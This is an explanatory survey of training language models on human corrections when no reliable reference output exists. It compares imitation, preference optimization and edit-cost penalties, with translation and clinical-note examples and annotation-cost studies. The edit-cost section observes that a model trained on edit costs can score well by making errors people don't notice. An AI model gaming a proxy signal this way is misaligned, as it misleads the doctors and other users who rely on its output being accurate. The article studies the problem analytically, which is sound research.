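# Learning from human corrections when no reliable reference output exists

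## What a correction is, and when a correct reference is missing

Learning from human corrections means training a machine-learning model on the changes people make to its output. A translator repairs a machine translation, or a doctor edits a note that software drafted from a consultation, and the developers record the change and train on it. Translators have been correcting machine output the longest. They call it post-editing, and it dates to the late 1970s, when institutions such as the European Commission put machine translation to everyday use. Learning from corrections is appealing largely because people already make them in the course of their work. But the usual training methods treat the corrected text as a known right answer, which is a problem because quite often nobody has one.

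In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, most of them translation students, corrected machine translations of English TED talks into German. The system translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald", which is off because German uses "dick" for a thick book but "dicht" for a dense forest. This is the *draft*, the model's output before anyone has corrected it. The *corrector*, the person who makes the change, turned it into "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald". The change is the *correction*, and the new sentence is the *corrected output*. The collection of talks also included a human translator's German version, "Auf der Insel war dichter Wald" ("On the island there was dense forest"). This is the *reference output*, an output that somebody takes to be right and either compares drafts with or trains a model on.

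The corrector fixed the incorrect word, but also replaced "Es war", which didn't need changing. The reference mentions an island, which no system could have inferred from that one English sentence. So a correction is a change that makes a draft better, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is right.

The same definition covers someone pushing a robot's arm onto a better path. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes a correction as a pair $(\xi, \Delta\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the behaviour the person saw and $\Delta\xi$ is the change, so the corrected behaviour is $\xi + \Delta\xi$. In that formalism, the change can lead to any behaviour and the person picks the best one, which is a strong assumption about someone fixing one word in a hurry.

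### What each kind of feedback asks of a person

A correction is one of several kinds of feedback a person can give. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, uses the example of a Portuguese sentence meaning "The best food in the world is Portuguese", mistranslated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". The survey shows a score, an error marking and a correction for this translation. The table below adds made-up examples of the other kinds of feedback.

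| Feedback | What the person hands back | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "The best food in the world is Portuguese", written from scratch | Produce a good output |
| Correction | "worst" → "best", "are" → "is" | Improve an output |
| Comment | "This reverses the meaning" | Recognise a fault and put it into words |
| Error marking | "worst": major error of accuracy; "are": minor error of fluency | Recognise which parts are wrong |
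| Rating | 0.7 | Recognise how good an output is |
| Preference pair | "The best food in the world are Portuguese" beats the draft | Recognise the better of two outputs |

Demonstrations require the most from the person giving feedback. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, defines a demonstration as a reference of optimal behaviour. It notes that people sometimes can't produce one, for example when the task is continuous control of a machine. Many people who couldn't steer every joint of a robot arm to fold a shirt could still nudge the arm when it goes wrong.

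Correcting an output is easier than producing one from scratch, but *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that the corrector still has to imagine a better course of action than the one the model took. Unlike a demonstration, a correction refers to something the person has just observed, and it usually covers a few steps rather than a whole task. The person who corrected the forest sentence did not have to translate it from nothing, but did have to come up with "dicht".

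The remaining kinds of correction require little or nothing more than recognizing a good answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says one of the main reasons preference data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But judging isn't always easy. Fernandes and colleagues warn that reducing a complex output to one number can be hard and ill-defined, and the 0.7 in the table doesn't show that a single word reversed the meaning. Markings and comments keep that detail. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) combines the two by having reviewers highlight the passages they like and dislike and attach a brief explanation, while the model does the rewriting.

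A person who prefers output A to output B in a preference pair is not claiming that A is correct. Both may be wrong, as in the last row of the table, but Lambert notes that a model can still learn from such a pair if the label is sound.

### Three ways to train on feedback

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Supervised fine-tuning* takes an input $x$ and a target output $y^*$, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so as to increase

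$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the target and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything before it. In words, the target becomes more probable, token by token. If the person gave a demonstration, the target is the demonstration. If the person gave a correction, the usual target is the corrected output, which standard practice, as Kreutzer and colleagues describe it, treats much like a gold-standard reference. Note that the sum runs over *every* token. Training on the corrected forest sentence raises the probability of "handelte sich um" along with that of "dichten", and a word that the corrector overlooked carries the same weight as a word that the corrector looked up in a dictionary.

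*Preference learning* starts from pairs, with a better output $y^+$ and a worse output $y^-$ for the same input. The common approach is to train a reward model, a network $r$ that assigns each output a single number, so that the probability of a person preferring $y^+$ comes out as

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and no particular score means "correct". A newer method, direct preference optimization, leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. A draft and its corrected version already form a preference pair, provided that the correction improved the draft.

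*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off, and that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Nobody shows it the right setting. It starts out switching at random, and a learning algorithm gradually shifts its *policy*, the rule that leads from temperature to action, towards whatever has earned more. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, a whole answer usually counts as one action, and the reward arrives at the end, often from a reward model. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

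$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression contains no target output. The method instead needs a score for whatever output the model produces.

### Four ways to lack a reliable reference

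Supervised fine-tuning is therefore the most vulnerable to an *unreliable reference*, meaning a reference output that may be wrong, incomplete or impossible to derive from the model's input. People use this term for several different problems, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Some requests have many good answers and no single correct one. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two serviceable poems. Asking which poem is correct makes no sense, whereas the question of who is president of the United States has a correct answer. Translation has a milder form of the same problem. When researchers generate error markings automatically by matching a draft against a reference, acceptable wording gets flagged as wrong. Kreutzer and colleagues found that this happened to a valid German rendering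 of "Hazara population". The reference in such a case is still fine to imitate, but it is a mistake to count every departure from it as an error.

Some references are simply wrong. One of the TED speakers mentions software called "cadnano". The translation system turned this into "Caboano", and the corrector left it that way, although the English sentence with the right name was on the screen. Training on that output as a target teaches the model a false name. In this case a right answer does exist, and a careful second reader could find it.

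A second reader can't help when the reference is true but depends on facts the model never received. To translate "I am a nomadic artist" into German, a translator has to choose between "Künstler", for a man, and "Künstlerin", for a woman. The reference has "Künstlerin", but the English sentence doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. The corrector, who knew nothing about the speaker either, left the masculine form unchanged. Training on the reference can only teach the model to guess the speaker's gender and state the guess as fact. The same problem occurs outside translation. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 45% of the clinician-edited notes from one medical documentation product contain at least one edit that the model's input does not support.

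The hardest case is when nobody can tell whether an output is right, as with research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It uses human judgement as the ground truth because nothing better is available, though it acknowledges that people often disagree. The amount of disagreement varies. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 machine-generated proposals and their scores correlated at 0.56, so one expert's scores account for less than a third of the variation in the other's. Some of this disagreement may be a matter of taste, as with the goldfish poems. Disagreement about the poems does no harm, because two of them can both be good. But a research project may lead nowhere, and the people grading the proposal can't look up whether it will.

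A real reference can fit more than one of these descriptions. The German sentence about the island is one of many good ways to describe a dense forest, and it also contains a fact that the English sentence lacks.

### When a checker makes the reference unnecessary

None of this does much damage if there is a *checker*, a procedure that decides whether an output is right without having a reference output. The most familiar checkers are in programming. Lambert gives the task of writing a function that returns the $n$th Fibonacci number, with three tests that require it to return 0 for $n=0$, 1 for $n=1$ and 55 for $n=10$. A program that passes all three earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. There are infinitely many correct programs, and the tests accept all of them. By contrast, when a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the developer checks its answer by looking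 for the number 77, and so needs the right answer in advance. Lambert recalls that he and his colleagues first meant to name this kind of training after "ground truth" rewards, but settled on "verifiable" rewards because a test can check outputs even when no single true answer exists.

The model produces several answers to each problem, the algorithm makes the passing answers more probable, and the cycle repeats. This training loop doesn't use a reference, so a missing one does no harm. If developers later want references for supervised fine-tuning, they can collect the answers that passed.

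A checker can catch only the errors its tests cover. For example, a program that returned 55 for every $n$ above 1 would pass Lambert's three tests.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had no reference proof to compare it with, but they didn't need one because experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

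No program can take a research proposal and return a pass or a fail, and the closest thing to a check is doing the research. Programs also can't check most of what matters in a clinical note. If a doctor adds that a patient's knee is less swollen than last week, software can't verify it because it never had the evidence from the examination room. Developers who train on the edited note have only the doctor's statement and the draft that the doctor changed.

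## Three ways to train on an edited output

The record of a doctor's edit has three parts: the context $x$ (here the conversation with the patient), the draft $y$ and the corrected output $y'$. Take a made-up case. A patient takes two aspirin a day and has mild chest pain, and the software drafts these ten words:

> Patient takes one aspirin daily and reports no chest pain.

The draft states both the dose and the level of pain incorrectly. The doctor is in a hurry, changes "no" pain to "mild" and overlooks the dose. The corrected output is better than the draft, but the dose is still wrong.

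*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train on this record. The first trains the model to imitate $y'$. The second uses $y'$ as the better output in a preference pair and $y$ as the worse one. The third discards the doctor's text and penalizes $y$ by the *edit cost*, a measure of how much the doctor changed. Each method relies on a different assumption about the doctor and handles the overlooked dose differently.

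### Imitating the corrected output

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning with the corrected output as the target, so the loss for a model $\pi$ is

$$L_{\text{imitate}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}).$$

This example treats each word as one token to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the model gives "one" a probability of 0.6 (and "two" 0.3), "mild" 0.1 (and "no" 0.5), and each of the other eight words 0.9. With natural logarithms, "mild" adds 2.30 to the loss, "one" adds 0.51, and the other eight words together add 0.84, for a total of about 3.7.

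A training step raises the model's internal score for each target word in proportion to one minus the word's current probability. That quantity is 0.9 for "mild", which the doctor wanted, but it is also 0.4 for "one", four times its value for an ordinary word. Because "one" and "two" compete for the same probability, raising the score for "one" makes "two", the right dose, less likely. The doctor never commented on the dose, but the loss is the same as if the doctor had approved it.

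So imitation makes sense if $y'$ is close to the best possible output. That may be true when a careful editor has time to spare, but it isn't true of the doctor's edit in the example.

### Preferring the corrected output to the draft

The preference loss requires only that $y'$ be better than $y$. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that edits are an especially good source of preference pairs. An annotator choosing between two plausible translations may hesitate because one may be more fluent and the other more faithful, but an editor creates one translation specifically to improve the other.

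The usual loss for these pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the previous section's reinforcement-learning objective, with its penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

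In words, take the starting model's probabilities, scale up the outputs with high reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which makes it impractical to compute. But only the difference between the two rewards affects the preference, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it drops out. That leaves a loss made up entirely of probabilities that a language model can supply:

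$$L_{\text{prefer}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The first fraction is how many times more probable the corrected output has become since training began, and the second is the same quantity for the draft. The factor $\beta$ scales these changes, so when it is small, the model has to move far from its starting point to separate the two outputs. As in a reward model, $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability that the doctor prefers $y'$, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1.

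Before training, both fractions equal 1, the difference is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Each step then raises the log-probability of $y'$ and lowers that of $y$. The step is larger for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

In the example, the draft and the corrected output share their first seven words, including the wrong dose, "one". The upward and downward pushes cancel exactly for those words, so DPO doesn't directly reinforce the wrong dose, but it doesn't fix it either. We can't expect much more from a pair in which the doctor overlooked the error. *TAB-PO* (2026) describes a drawback of this cancellation. If the model is unsure about a *right* word that both outputs share, DPO gives that word no direct support.

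A worse problem is that DPO controls only the gap between the two outputs. Suppose training raises "mild" from 0.1 to 0.2, lowers "no" from 0.5 to 0.4, and leaves the probabilities of all other words in the two notes unchanged. The fractions are 2 and 0.8, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.648. Suppose instead that training lowers "mild" to 0.05 and "no" to 0.1. The fractions are then 0.5 and 0.2. Since $2/0.8$ and $0.5/0.2$ are both 2.5, the loss is again 0.648. But the doctor's word has become *less* likely, and 85% of the probability is now on words that neither the software nor the doctor chose.

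*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that something like this can happen in a toy model that ignores word order. In that model, DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the probability of the preferred output and moves probability towards sequences containing only the words that most distinguish it from the rejected one. For the aspirin note, that would be the word "mild" repeated ten times. Real language models use word order, so the result is a warning about the loss function and doesn't predict what any particular model will write.

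Edits are prone to this problem because they are usually small. In the clinical data from *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), doctors and scribes changed about 6% of the tokens. In the example, "chest pain" comes after the edit, so DPO raises its probability after "mild" and lowers it after "no", although nobody objected to those words. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) criticizes DPO on lightly edited summaries for the same reason.

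Yao and colleagues had already proposed SALT as a way round this. An algorithm lines up the draft with the corrected output and sorts the words into kept, added and removed. Kept and added words get the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, which makes them more probable. Removed words get $-\log(1-p)$, which makes them less probable. SALT therefore makes "mild" more probable and "no" less probable, and continues to reinforce "chest pain". The researchers trained on 1,279 short passages from notes that seven physicians' practices had edited. On other edited notes, a model trained by plain imitation scored 57.8 for word overlap with the human version, and SALT raised this to 58.4. In a separate comparison on GPT-2, a small and old model, SALT scored 39.4, imitation 38.1 and DPO 37.9. These gains are small, and SALT shares imitation's weakness, because it counts "one" as a kept word and reinforces it in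 both texts.

Larger tests with real translators' edits suggest that imitation and preference learning have different effects. Berger and colleagues trained a model on edited English–Russian translations from Microsoft and graded it with an automatic quality score out of 100. Before training, the model scored 65.1, partly because it often translated its own instructions instead of the text. Training with a close relative of DPO raised the score to only 72.9. Imitation raised it to 93.6, and imitation followed by preference training raised it to 94.4, slightly above the 93.8 of the translators' own versions. Berger and colleagues explain that preference training re-ranks outputs. If the model gives both the draft and the corrected output very low probability, training can reverse their order and still leave both very unlikely. In German, which the model could already translate well, preference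 training alone did about as well as imitation.

A sound preference can also be useless if it comes from edits to an older, weaker model's output. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a newer translation model with a large collection of edits that translators had made to the output of Amazon's older systems. The edits improved the old drafts but stayed close to their wording, and the newer model's own translations were already better in most respects. Training on 24,000 English–Hindi edits with imitation raised the share of translations that passed all seven of an automated judge's quality checks by 1.8 percentage points, while training with DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the noise.

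Their own method lowers the probability of both old texts, but lowers the draft's more than the corrected output's. It adds a penalty whenever the new model's original translation loses probability, and another for drifting from the starting model at any single token. With this method, the share rose by 14.9 points, and professional translators who graded a subset found a gain of 13.8. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the judge and 3.5 according to the translators. The gains came from style and fluency, which the researchers had selected the Hindi edits for. A corrected output can therefore be better than the draft and still be a poor guide to what the model should write now.

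### Using the edit cost as a penalty

The edit cost is usually a Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing this distance by the length of the draft makes long and short texts comparable. The doctor replaced one word out of ten, so the cost $c$ is 0.1.

To train on costs, developers first fit a cost model $f$, which predicts how much people will edit a given draft, by minimising the squared error $\sum_i (f(x_i, y_i) - c_i)^2$ over the records. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that minimises

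$$L_{\text{cost}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[f(x,y)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This is the objective from the previous section with the predicted cost as a negative reward. It doesn't include the corrected output itself. The number 0.1 doesn't show that the problem was the word "no", so the learning algorithm has to locate the problem by trying other drafts and comparing their predicted costs. The advantage is that the cost model can score drafts that nobody has edited.

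All this relies on the size of an edit, which is often a poor measure of how bad the draft was. Suppose another doctor makes the same fix but prefers to put symptoms first, and writes "Patient reports mild chest pain and takes one aspirin daily". The medical content is identical to the first doctor's version, but the edit cost is 0.8 instead of 0.1. Yao and colleagues warn that an edit alone doesn't reveal whether the user was fixing an error or following a personal taste. The wrong dose, which could matter more than the order, adds nothing to the edit cost because the doctor didn't see it. A model trained on edit costs can therefore do well by making errors that people don't notice.

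The three losses also treat an unchanged draft differently. Imitation reinforces every word of it. The preference loss stays at $\log 2$ whatever the model does, so the model learns nothing from it. The edit cost is 0, the best possible score. Unchanged drafts can be common. In Berger and colleagues' Russian data, translators left 57% of the drafts unchanged.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, aimed to minimise the total edit cost without changing the model's weights. In their method, CIPHER, a language model compares a draft with its edited version and describes what the user seems to want, such as "bullet points". For each new document, the system retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past cases and adds them to the prompt. The user can read and change these descriptions. In 200 rounds with GPT-4 simulating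 the user, the best versions of CIPHER cut the edit cost by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Two simpler methods that inferred a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning. In a small check with people, three volunteers edited toward assigned preferences and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to those of a system that was given the preferences.

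### When people fix only part of a draft

Misra and colleagues tried to work out mathematically when to trust each of the three signals. They model the user with $q(y' \mid x, y)$, the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. The best policy, $\pi^*$, minimizes the expected edit cost plus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. "Best" here therefore means producing text that these users would leave alone, even though that text may be false.

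Their main assumption is what they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

If the best policy makes the note with "mild" thirty times as probable as the note with "no", then doctors must change "no" to "mild" thirty times as often as they would change "mild" to "no". Users may sometimes make a draft worse, as long as they do so less often, in the right proportion. It follows from this equation that the probability of $y'$ being the corrected version of $y$, and not the other way round, is

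$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is now the *average* edit cost of an output. This has the same form as the preference formula behind DPO, with a low cost playing the role of a high reward. That justifies using DPO on edits, even though the model wrote only one of the two outputs.

They also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of producing the single best output. A user with a high $\gamma$ often fixes everything at once, while one with a low $\gamma$ may fix one thing and leave the rest.

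These two assumptions lead to a *contraction lemma*. Write $q \circ \pi$ for the distribution of corrected outputs when the drafts come from policy $\pi$, and measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

$$\| q \circ \pi - \pi^* \| \le (1 - \gamma)\, \| \pi - \pi^* \|.$$

Editing removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance to the best policy. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the corrected outputs are at most 0.6 away. To prove this, one first sums the balance equation over all drafts, which shows that editing leaves the best policy unchanged because the edits in each direction even out. Every draft also has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of becoming the best output, so a share $\gamma$ of the edited outputs is the same whichever policy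 wrote the drafts. This share cancels when one compares the two policies, leaving at most $1-\gamma$ of the original difference.

To show that the assumptions can hold, Misra and colleagues construct a user who picks a corrected output in the same way whatever the draft was. But real correctors' edits remain tied to the draft's wording, as Dhaipule and colleagues observe. And for a page of prose, the chance that somebody produces one exact text is tiny, so $\gamma$ is close to 0 and the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Edits may still bring drafts much closer than the lemma guarantees. The theory is most useful as an account of what goes wrong with each method.

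The theorem on imitation bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best policy. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of edits grows, but halving it takes four times as many edits. The second, which doesn't include the number of edits, is proportional to $1-\gamma$ and to the distance between the starting model and the best policy (or, in another version of the bound, to the square root of that distance).

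The aspirin note shows why. Suppose the software always drafts the wrong dose in cases like this one, and doctors catch it three times out of ten. Then seven out of ten corrected outputs contain the wrong dose. A model trained to imitate them will learn to write the wrong dose 70% of the time, and a million more notes will only bring it closer to that rate. If people fix drafts only partly, imitating their corrected outputs doesn't teach the model to produce the best output. Developers could deploy the new model, collect edits to its drafts and train again, and in theory each round would bring its outputs closer still to the best ones. Misra and colleagues analyse such a procedure but didn't test it.

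The theorem on preferences has no such leftover error. Given enough edits, DPO gets as close to the best policy as one likes, and $\gamma$ doesn't appear in the theorem. In the seven notes where the doctor overlooked the dose, "one" is in both outputs and cancels. In the other three, "two" is preferred to "one", so every pair that differs on the dose ranks the correct dose higher. The theorem does require coverage, which means that the edited drafts must resemble what the trained model will write closely enough for a ranking learned on them to still hold. The worse the coverage, the more edits DPO needs.

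For edit costs, the theorem again guarantees reaching the best policy with enough data, without needing the balance equation. The amount needed depends on how often the starting model already writes the kind of output that the best policy favours, and on how complicated the cost function is. But the proof relies on a pessimistic version of the method, which takes the highest cost predicted for each draft by any cost function that fits the records. This is generally impractical to compute, and Misra and colleagues left cost-based reinforcement learning out of their experiments.

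### Strong and weak simulated users

The experiments used Gao and colleagues' two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails. Each type of document has a list of preferences, such as "second person narrative, brief, show emotions". The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which was shown neither the list nor the type of document. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user.

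They created two versions of this user. The *strong* user edits a draft to satisfy every preference on the list, while the *weak* user picks only some of them to satisfy each time. Both would be happy with the same final text, so they differ mainly in $\gamma$. The researchers collected each user's edits to 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, trained the models, and measured the strong user's average edit cost over 200 new documents, whichever user supplied the training edits.

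| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Lower is better, and a cost can exceed 1 because a user may add more words than the draft contained.

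Imitation performs as the theory predicts. With the strong user's edits to summaries, it nearly halves the cost. With the weak user's edits, it barely reduces the cost even with 20,000 examples, though this result varied a lot between the three runs (standard deviation 0.19). DPO beats imitation on both tasks when the edits are partial.

The theory doesn't obviously explain DPO's worst result, though. When trained on the strong user's summaries, the better of the two sets of edits, DPO did worse than no training at all. Poor coverage might be the cause, but the experiment doesn't measure it. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off every method's outputs after 200 characters of repetition. The repetition looks a bit like the toy model's slide towards a few distinguishing words, but Misra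 and colleagues don't investigate its cause.

Since each method fails somewhere, Misra and colleagues tried two combinations. *Early ensembling* trains one model on the preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the imitation loss. It was by far the best method for summaries, with costs of 0.21 and 0.36, but for emails with the weak user's edits it was no better than the untrained model. They suspect the choice of $\lambda$ was the problem. They chose it by checking how well each model predicted 200 held-out edits, which tests imitation and so may not pick the model that people would edit least.

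*Late ensembling* postpones the choice until the models are in use. The developers train one model by imitation, one with DPO and one with both losses. For each new document, a simple algorithm picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{average cost so far} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $t$ is the number of documents so far and $N$ is how often that model has had a turn. The second term favours models that have had few turns, so that one unlucky draft doesn't rule a model out for good. Late ensembling was never the best method in any column, because it spends some of its 200 documents on the weaker models. But it was never terrible either. In no column was its average cost more than about 0.08 above the best method's, compared with 0.15 for early ensembling, 0.57 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. Misra and colleagues also report a worst-case gap of their own, which comes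 to 0.16 for both combinations, so the results give little reason to prefer one over the other. The pattern was similar when a third language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user in the final test.

All the users in these experiments, in training and in testing, were language models, and unusually convenient ones. The researchers had written down every preference in advance, so each draft had a definite target. The weak user was instructed to edit towards part of that target. The preferences were almost entirely about style, and nobody tested what happens when the user believes something false and edits it into the text. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

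## What correcting costs, and cheaper ways to point out an error

A language model can simulate the user and edit 30,000 drafts for the price of the computing time. Human correctors are slower, and they either want to be paid or take the time from other work. So it matters how much effort a correction takes, and whether something quicker, such as clicking on the words that are wrong, could teach a model as much.

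### Seconds, keystrokes, words and clicks

The obvious measure of effort is time. Translation researchers also count keystrokes and mouse actions and divide the total by the length of the text in characters. Others use the share of words changed, which is the edit cost from the previous section. For images, researchers usually count clicks, marked pixels or hand-drawn outlines.

These measures can give very different results for the same correction. The doctor who changed "no" to "mild" in the aspirin note needed about six actions (two clicks and four letters), or 0.1 per character, and changed a tenth of the words. The doctor who also moved the symptoms to the front had an edit cost of 0.8, but that edit takes perhaps a dozen actions with cut and paste. A doctor who spends a minute checking an accurate note against the patient's record and changes nothing scores 0 on both measures.

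Counting clicks has the same problem, because much of the effort in correcting is looking for errors, which clicks don't measure. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews research on correcting image segmentation, the task of deciding which pixels belong to an object such as a tumour or a root. It discusses an experiment by Benenson, Popov and Ferrari in which annotators fixed outlines in three rounds, with up to four clicks per round. Deciding that an outline needed no clicks still took about four seconds. Rounds with four clicks went faster than rounds with three, perhaps because someone who stops at three has first searched for a fourth error. Later rounds also took longer, which fits the idea that small errors are harder to find than large ones.

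### Correcting a translation versus marking its errors

Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first user study to compare correcting translations with only marking their errors. Each of their ten participants worked through 300 sentences from TED talks. They corrected 100, clicked on the wrong words in another 100, and chose one of the two methods for each of the last 100. Everyone received €100, and the work took between 2 and 4.5 hours.

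Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, or 42 seconds longer on average. It also took 20 times as many actions per character (0.6 against 0.03), and participants changed a little more than twice as many words as they marked. The paper concludes that marking needs "several orders of magnitude" less effort, but the largest of these differences, the factor of 20, is only just over one order of magnitude.

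The factor of five may not carry over to other settings. The participants always corrected first and marked second, so they had practised on 100 sentences and knew the system's typical mistakes before they started marking. This may have made the factor too large. They also could not use dictionaries, which may have made it too small, because working translators often have to look up the right word to correct an error but can usually mark the wrong one without doing so.

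Participants left 26.2% of the sentences unmarked when they only had to mark errors, but left only 3 of more than a thousand unedited when they had to correct them. The drafts in the two sets scored about equally on automatic measures, so the difference comes mostly from the method. Some of the unmarked sentences contained errors that marking can't express, but many of the edits must still have been to sentences that the same people would have left unmarked.

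Needless editing, such as the rewritten opening of the forest sentence, is the first of three faults that Kreutzer and colleagues found when they compared the corrected outputs with the references.

They call the second fault the "telephone game" effect, after the party game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person. One speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the present-day ocean. The system took "today" as the time of looking and wrote "Ich betrachte heute die Chemie des Ozeans". The corrector improved the verb but changed "heute" to "täglich", so that the speaker now researches the chemistry of the seas every day. The correction kept the machine's misreading and took the translation further from the original. This tends to happen when a mistake reads fluently and the sentence has more obvious problems elsewhere.

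The third fault is missing context. The correctors saw neither the video nor the full transcript, so they couldn't supply facts such as the speaker's gender.

Marking leads to fewer needless edits because it gives people less freedom, but it doesn't help with missing context. People also can't use it to show that a word is missing or in the wrong place. For example, when the system left "ordinarily" out of its translation of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", the participants had no way to mark the omission. When they had a choice, they marked 61.9% of the sentences, and the most common policy was to correct when something needed inserting or moving. Yet six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting, although marking would have earned them more per hour.

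Marks were also less consistent than corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between participants, alpha was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for marks. When the same person saw the same sentence twice, it was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for marks. The researchers calculated alpha from the share of words changed or marked in each sentence, not from which words those were, so people seem to differ a lot in how bad a word has to be before they mark it.

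### Training on marks

To train on marks, Kreutzer and colleagues maximise

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y$ is the draft and $\delta_t$ is $-0.5$ for a marked word and $+0.5$ for any other. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output, except that the marked words become less probable. If the doctor had only marked "no" in the aspirin note, training would push "no" down and the other nine words up, including the wrong dose. It would provide no direct evidence for "mild". The model would have to find the replacement among the words it already considers likely.

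They fine-tuned the translation system on a little over 1,000 sentences of each kind and tested it on 1,043 others. TER is roughly the share of words someone would have to edit to match the reference, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with the reference, so higher is better.

| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrected sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
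| A fifth of the corrected sentences | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All marked sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| The same drafts with random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Making a fifth of the corrections took about as long as making all the marks, so the third and fourth rows compare the two methods at equal annotation time. Marks do better on TER and BLEU and tie on METEOR. When the researchers trained on subsets of different sizes, marks were more efficient from about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of annotation onward, though their results also varied more.

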